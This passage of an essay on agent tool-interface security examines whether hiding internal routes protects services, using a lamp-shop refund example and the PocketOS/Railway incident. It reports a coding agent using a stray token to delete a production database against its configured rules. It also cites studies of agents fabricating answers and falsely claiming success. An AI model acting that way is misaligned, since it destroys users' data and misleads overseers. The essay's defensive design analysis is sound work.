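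A fourth principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access by default rather than list what to block. This works better because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

Hiding internal routes still has some value. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish protection from mistake prevention, which stops accidents but not a determined user. Leaving a payment route unlisted is mistake prevention. The distinction is less clear for AI agents than for people, because an agent with no bad intent may search persistently for a way around an obstacle and reach a hidden route.

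OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the same principles to language models. It tells developers to enforce authorization in the systems behind a tool rather than let the model decide whether an action is allowed. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice. OWASP also warns against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command. Cloudflare's `execute` looks risky by that standard, though less so if every endpoint its code can reach checks the user's permissions.

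Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in 2026. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it's the risk on which expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce limits while agents run. Owners have another reason to enforce their limits because attackers, according to Meiri (2026) in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, increasingly map tool schemas and the boundaries of safeguards before they act. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a firewall for AI systems, so it has an interest in the warning.

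### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its production database, hosted by Railway, on 24 April 2026 (date from AI Incident Database, *PocketOS*). In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.

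Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches this on the main points. It doesn't name the customer but confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume without being told to. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) connects the two accounts and reports that Railway recovered the data.

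The deletion took effect immediately because Railway's safeguard covered the dashboard but not the API. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The lamp shop has the same flaw, with checks on the staff page but none in the payment route. Railway hadn't hidden the delete operation, which was part of its public API. Removing the operation from the tool list of Railway's MCP server wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent didn't go through that server.

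The agent's instructions didn't prevent the deletion, although Crane says his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. He concludes that such rules are only advice and that the API and its tokens must enforce them.

Crane and Railway disagree about those tokens. Crane wrote that every token had full power over the API. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating one made the broadest the easiest to get. Railway's *Public API* partly supports Abdelwahab, because it lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project. However, it mentions no limit on which operations each type allows, which supports Crane's complaint that a token he made for domains could also delete data.

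People can make the same mistake without an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API call. The customer doesn't mention an agent in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions could now also be undone for 48 hours. The operation is still public, so this fix relies entirely on enforcement.

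Railway's own agent is supposed to hold destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. In May, a user complained that it had wiped a production volume (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot answered that the changes had never taken effect, because the user's screenshots showed them as discarded. Another user, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups. Nobody from Railway replied in that thread, so the report is unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, the review step either failed or didn't apply.

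Two incidents from 2025 show other ways hiding routes can be irrelevant. Adversa AI traces the Salesloft Drift breach, which affected more than 700 organizations, to the theft of a single token for OAuth, a standard that lets users grant applications access to their accounts. An unlisted route offers little protection against someone whose credential works on it. Zealynx lists a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, that allowed access across customer boundaries. That interface was meant for agents, so hiding lower layers wouldn't have fixed the flaw. Each vendor mentions its case only briefly, and both cases are weaker evidence than the Railway incidents.

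### Making a reachable route safe

The lamp shop can start by making the payment route accept only the number of a refund record, instead of a payment number and an amount. The route would look up the amount and destination in that record, and refuse the request if the record is missing, unapproved or already paid. Only the refund code would have permission to create and approve records. A caller who reached the route could then only trigger a refund that the shop had already approved.

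This doesn't require copying every rule into every layer. If three programs each had their own version of the 30-day limit, the shop could update two and forget the third. Instead, the refund code can apply the limit once and record the approval, and the payment route can check for that record. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can access its data, and other programs can call them only at specified entry points. A tool list also names entry points, but it doesn't prevent calls to anything else.

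#### Credentials for each user

With per-user credentials, a request carries the permissions of the person it serves. OWASP recommends this, and its example of bad design is a tool that fetches one user's documents through an account that can read everyone's. Salesforce's hosted MCP servers apply each user's permissions, including limits on individual records and fields. Salesforce, which has a commercial interest in customers choosing the hosted version, warns that customers who build their own proxy around its API bypass the platform's security controls.

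A user's full permissions can still be far more than a task needs. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance executive whose agent only has to check today's meetings. If the agent receives the executive's own token, it can also read all their email and open every document. An assistant with per-user credentials would be unable to refund a stranger's order, but it could still refund every order its own user has placed.

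#### Narrow tokens that expire

Narrower tokens address this. OWASP's separate list of risks for agents (2025) includes identity and privilege abuse, and Descope quotes its advice to issue "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task". The lamp shop could issue a token that works for ten minutes and permits one refund on order 1042. If the token leaked into a file, it would be useless to anyone who found it the next day.

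The PocketOS case shows that this can fail in practice because people take the token that is easiest to create. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, a protection mechanism has to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. Railway's MCP server now prompts users to choose which workspaces and projects a client may reach, and it uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool or, as in April, use another interface, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

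#### Network limits and approvals

The shop can configure the payment route to accept network connections only from the machine that runs the refund code, so outsiders can't reach it directly even with a valid credential. This is much stronger than leaving the route off a list, but an outsider may still get in through a tool on that machine that fetches any address it receives.

A gateway in front of the MCP server can add another check. Soria Parra and Delimarsky explain that each request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse calls without reading their contents. The lamp shop's gateway could reject everything except `request_refund` and a status lookup. The refund code would still have to check whose order the caller had named, because the gateway couldn't tell that from the header.

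For serious actions, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by email or text message. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, two keys are safer than one if different people or programs hold them. So an emailed confirmation adds little protection if the customer's assistant also reads the customer's email.

### What hiding costs

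An agent that sees only the public action has less information when something fails. Suppose the card processor declines the €80 refund because the customer's card has expired, and the shop returns only "refund failed". The assistant doesn't know to ask the customer for a new card, and may retry a call that will never work. An auditor has a similar problem if the public action records only the final result. Extra layers can also hide activity from the service underneath. Salesforce says that a custom proxy removes its record of individual requests.

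Hiding internal routes can also make recovery harder. If the shop pays a refund but the ledger entry fails, an assistant with only `request_refund` can't fix the entry, so the customer and the bookkeeper have to wait for the shop's own code or staff. PocketOS had a worse version of this problem. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old copy and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A reliable status page might have saved much of that work without giving him access to the raw storage layer, which would have been the wrong remedy.

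Hiding routes can also push agents towards interfaces that suit them less. An assistant that can't get a refund through the shop's tools might click through the website instead, or help the customer dispute the charge with the card issuer. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it used a token and an API that nobody had meant it to use. Better error messages might not have stopped it, but an agent with an approved way to finish its task has less reason to look for another.

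The shop can avoid some of these problems by exposing information but not control. A read-only status action could report which step a refund has reached, why the processor declined it and whether a person needs to act. Auditors could get a separate credential for the full log. Neither would let anyone move money, but both would still need permission checks because payment details are private.

### Telling hiding apart from enforcement

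Most services that hide their internal routes also protect them in other ways, so a low number of incidents doesn't show which measure deserves the credit. An experiment could separate them by building four versions of the same shop. The payment route would be listed or unlisted, and its checks would be on or off. Let H be the number of harmful payments per 1,000 tasks. The benefit of hiding is then

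without checks: H(listed, off) − H(unlisted, off)

with checks: H(listed, on) − H(unlisted, on)

If the first difference is large and the second is close to zero, hiding prevents mistakes only where enforcement is missing. If the second is still large, hiding covers gaps in the checks. To decide whether hiding alone is enough, an owner needs to know the benefit of enforcement for an unlisted route, which is H(unlisted, off) − H(unlisted, on).

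The tasks would have to include conditions in which hiding is likely to fail. In some runs, the researchers could leave a working credential where the agent might find it, plant an instruction in a product review, or make the public refund action fail. They should use agents that can explore, because an agent limited to the listed tools could never reach the hidden route, and hiding would appear to work every time. They should count refused attempts as well as harmful payments, and measure how often agents complete legitimate refunds and explain failures correctly. A fifth version, with the hidden route blocked at the network, would show how much of the benefit comes from making the route unreachable.

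Railway may already have useful data. Its API offered volume deletion both before and after the change, and the new 48-hour delay affected only what happened after a deletion request. The company could compare how many volumes customers permanently lost in the months before and after the change. Publicity complicates the comparison, because customers who read about PocketOS may have replaced their broad tokens at the same time. Counting how often customers used the new undo option would help, because the old API would have made each of those deletions permanent.

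## Whether a stronger model makes up for a weaker interface

Railway's 48-hour undo and the lamp shop's limit of one refund per order work the same way with any model. Descriptions, error messages and status replies help only if a model interprets them well, and models keep getting better at that. The shop's owner might reasonably wonder whether a careful interface is worth the work if next year's assistants will manage without one.

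One view is that stronger models will make up for weaker interfaces. Developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check results and recover from errors, as Guo and colleagues describe in their survey. An assistant trained this way could read "Refund a paid order", guess that refunds have a time limit, and look up the order after a timeout without anyone telling it to.

The opposing view is that even a strong model can't infer some of the information a weak interface leaves out. By Wang's argument about lost replies, the model has to guess whether a refund was paid if both cases look the same to it. In the earlier example, the shop had paid in 60 of 100 such cases. An agent that can't look up the refund, retry safely or refer the customer to staff should expect at least 40 mistakes, unless other evidence, such as news of an outage, helps it tell the cases apart.

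### From SWE-agent to whole harnesses

SWE-agent, a 2024 system for fixing software, improved when its commands changed but its model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the interface. Guo and colleagues describe the gain on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, as substantial.

Later work extended the idea from commands to the whole harness. One system, Meta-Harness, searches for better harness configurations. The survey concludes that performance is a property of the model and harness together. That is awkward for the lamp shop, which controls neither and can change only its own end of the interface.

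Comparing interfaces with the same model can show that the interface matters for that model, but not whether a stronger model would still benefit from the better interface. To test that, researchers have to vary both the model and the interface.

### AFT-Bench

Wang partly does this in AFT-Bench (AFT stands for agent-first tooling). Each comparison uses two runs that share the same task, backend, starting state, fault and model, and differ only in the relevant part of the interface. In the lost-reply test, for example, one run uses a plain interface and the other uses one that recognizes a repeated request. The surrounding software must not silently repair the plain interface, and the richer interface must not do the task for the agent.

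Wang first ran the comparisons with a fixed program in place of a model to confirm that each fault occurred and each mechanism responded. Wang then froze the tasks and scoring and ran Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six workloads, producing 2,385 result rows.

| What the interface added | Situation | Change across the three models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search instead of a full list | Catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools | 4,013 fewer tokens | 1,976 to 6,231 |
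| A way to resume a job | Brief interruption | Recovery up 100 points | No variation |
| Job records that outlast the process | Loss of the running process | Recovery up 100 points | No variation |
| Recognition of repeated requests | Reply lost after the action took effect | Duplicate effects down 56.9 points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Stronger checks when an action runs | Data or permissions changed since the agent planned it | Unsafe commits down 50.0 points | 30.6 to 68.1 |
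| A check of the final state | Tool reports the wrong outcome | False final claims down 27.8 points | 18.1 to 37.5 |

Tool search saved tokens without making the right tool harder to find. Wang also repeated the tests of duplicate effects and unsafe commits on a SQLite database stored on disk. An unsafe commit is an action that goes ahead on outdated data or without current permission. In these tests, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

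#### Differences between the models

The effect of the final-state check varied the most between models. It cut false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT received the evidence and could use it, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims that the check would have prevented. GPT also benefited less than the other two from protection against duplicates.

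This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can replace part of an interface, but the replacement is incomplete. An assistant that tells a customer "I couldn't confirm the refund" avoids a false claim, but the customer still needs a status lookup or other evidence from the shop to know whether €80 is on its way.

The result also doesn't show that strength made the difference. The models come from three companies, which may have trained them to be more or less cautious for reasons unrelated to strength. Running a weaker and a stronger version of the same model through both interfaces would be a better test. Wang treats the differences between models as exploratory, because the analysis rests on only eight groups of related tasks.

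Resumable jobs and durable records helped all three models equally. Every run with the mechanism recovered, and every run without it failed. The design made this result likely, since an agent can't resume a job if the interface doesn't let it. The 100-point gains confirm that a model can't supply a missing operation, but they don't measure how much a real service would gain.

Wang chose faults that would activate each mechanism, so the other figures also measure what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. If the lamp shop lost 1% of its replies, a reduction of 56.9 percentage points would prevent about 57 duplicate payments in 10,000 refunds, assuming that customers' assistants behaved like the agents in the test. Most of the tests used synthetic services, so results could differ with a real payment system. Wang, an independent researcher and the study's only author, fixed the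 analysis plan before seeing the combined results but didn't register it publicly.

### Better descriptions and stricter schemas

A vague tool description can also make an interface weak. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up the year a scientific work appeared. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", which isn't the title of a work. When the description asked for the full title, the agent supplied *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

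The researchers, at the software company Intuit, trained a small model to make such improvements. Early in training, it mostly saw descriptions together with records of successful and failed calls. They gradually reduced the share of examples with records, so it learned to rewrite a description from the original text and schema alone. They then tested it on tools it hadn't seen, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

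| Test | Completed with original descriptions | Completed with rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one-step requests | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, multi-step requests | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| Film database | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 49.3% |

The gains also grew with the number of tools available. On BFCL, the function-calling test, newer models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4. Stronger models may need less help, but the smaller gains could also be due to BFCL being a different kind of test.

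A more direct comparison used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the agent. The researchers either rewrote the descriptions, trained the agent on tool use, or did both:

| Agent and descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, original descriptions | 37.4% | 54.1% |
| Trained agent, original descriptions | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Original agent, rewritten descriptions | 40.1% | 62.1% |
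| Trained agent, rewritten descriptions | 41.8% | 62.9% |

The training helped as much as rewriting on StableToolBench, whose tools are similar to those used in training. On RestBench, which consists of the film and Spotify services, rewriting helped far more. But training on one set of tools is only one way to strengthen a model, and a larger model might adapt better. The small model scored 54.1% on RestBench, higher than GPT-4.1 scored on either service, so the two sets of results probably aren't comparable.

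These gains partly support the optimistic view. The rewriting model has only four billion parameters and never called the new tools, so it must have inferred much of what it added from the schema and general knowledge, for example that a latitude lies between −90 and 90. A capable agent could make the same inferences itself. But the rewriting model can also invent limits that a service doesn't enforce. For the lamp shop, it might write that refunds close after 14 days, a plausible rule that would lead an assistant to turn away a customer on day 20.

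Stricter schemas can reduce badly formed tool calls without reducing bad calls overall. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same facts about its tools in three forms: prose, JSON Schema, and JSON Schema with detailed error messages. The tasks involved finding faults in software from logs, measurements and code. Switching from prose to JSON Schema cut the average number of badly formed calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid, unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03, so the total number of bad calls rose slightly. Adding detailed error messages improved neither count, and the model completed none of the tasks in any condition.

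The study used eight tasks, three random seeds and one compressed model with half a billion parameters, so the zero success rate mostly reflects how weak the model was. The results can't show how schemas affect a model that sometimes succeeds, but they show that an interface can correct the form of a call without improving the decision behind it. For example, if an assistant asks for a refund when the customer wanted a replacement, `request_refund` will accept the call because the input is valid. A stronger model is the obvious remedy for this kind of error.

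### Failures that look like successes

Agents often fail to use the evidence they have, though both views assume that a capable model will at least do that. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into multi-step tasks for six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms.

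Adding an instruction to check every result didn't help the two models that received it. Three of the six models Kraishan tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of their ordinary counterparts, and they recovered about as often. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), removing step-by-step reasoning made agents 8.3 points more likely to state a wrong answer as fact, which seems to point the other way. But the two studies measured different things. Kraishan judged detection by what an agent wrote after the fault, so a model that noticed a problem and said nothing counted as missing it.

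Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 trials with faults. In one, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of trials with partial results like this, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated in only 5.5% of all trials but in 27.2% of those with partial results. A stronger model that monitored the agents and checked their answers against tool outputs cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Such checks can miss errors like the sales total, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the tool returned.

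The agent may also claim success for work it did not finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rates ranged from 13% to 89% across the models in the study's two benchmarks, so the choice of model matters.

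A clear failure signal helps a lot. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) always returned an unusable tool result and varied how it looked. When the tool returned an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash never made up a value or a false reason for withholding one. When the tool returned "ok" but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the model made up one or the other in 45.3% of trials. Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall fabrication rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Unlike Kraishan's instruction, this one gave the model something specific to say instead of an answer. The results in this study were also visibly unusable, which is another difference from Kraishan's. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, but Sethi and colleagues found similar patterns in three others.

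#### When the reply contains no clue

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied errors that an agent cannot detect by inspecting the API's reply. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

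In their main test, agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, while the service silently mishandled the request. Seven open models gave wrong counts 74.0% of the time on average. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so 70.2% of the time. Strength clearly wasn't decisive, because the best open model was wrong only 32% of the time. (Genentech, which ran the GPT tests, didn't release their logs, so outsiders can't check them in detail.)

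The fault is detectable with more queries. Let N(F) be the number of records that meet all the conditions in F, C the last of those conditions, and G the others. A correct service must satisfy

N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

Suppose the lamp shop has 120 delivered orders, 9 of which customers reported as damaged. The counts of damaged and undamaged orders should add up to 120. If the service ignores the damage filter, it returns 120 for both queries, and the total of 240 reveals the fault. An agent could run both queries itself, but it has little reason to when the first count looks plausible.

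Dip and colleagues had the harness run them and then compared ways to use the result with the seven open models:

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model received a warning | 70.1% |
| The model received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% |

Even with the warning and permission not to answer, error rates ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count worked for every model and cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% for the three GPT models. The harness prevented errors mostly by leaving the question unanswered, so a user who needed the count still had to get it some other way.

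The owner of a service can prevent the most common of these faults more simply, by making the service reject filter names it doesn't recognize. Some of the 15 APIs already did this. The `request_refund` schema declares the same rule with `additionalProperties: false`, but the shop's code has to enforce it. If it does, an assistant that misspells an input's name gets an explicit error, which agents usually notice.

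### Which gaps a model can fill

The evidence separates information that a model can work out from information it has to obtain, and both from rules that somebody else has to enforce. In the lamp shop, the line would fall roughly like this:

| Gap in the interface | What a stronger model can do | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| The description doesn't distinguish a refund from a replacement | Usually infer the difference | Add a sentence |
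| No text mentions the 30-day limit | Guess that a limit exists, but not its length | State the limit and enforce it |
| Order search ignores a misspelled filter | Cross-check the count, if it suspects a fault | Return an error |
| A reply gets lost, but a status lookup exists | Use the lookup before retrying | Keep the lookup accurate |
| A reply gets lost, and there is no lookup or protection against repeats | Guess, or refer the customer to staff | Allow one refund per order |
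| Staff may change the order just before a call | Read the order again, which shortens the risky interval | Check the version when the call runs |

In the first row, the shop can expect less trouble as models improve. The status lookup is harder to judge because an assistant has to decide to use it, and today's models differ widely in how carefully they check results. In the last two rows, a better model can reduce mistakes but can't guarantee the right outcome.

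Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest that an agent could combine its check of the final state, the tool's response, what it knows about which actions are safe to repeat, and the task's history into a level of confidence, then use that to decide whether to retry, wait, ask a person or stop. A stronger model would probably weigh these signals better, but that helps only where the signals differ between a paid refund and an unpaid one.

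The lamp shop also has to serve old and cheap assistants, so it can't drop its explanations as soon as the best models no longer need them. It may still have to revise the explanations as models change, as with Claude Code's to-do reminders, but it doesn't have to revise the limit of one refund per order for that reason.
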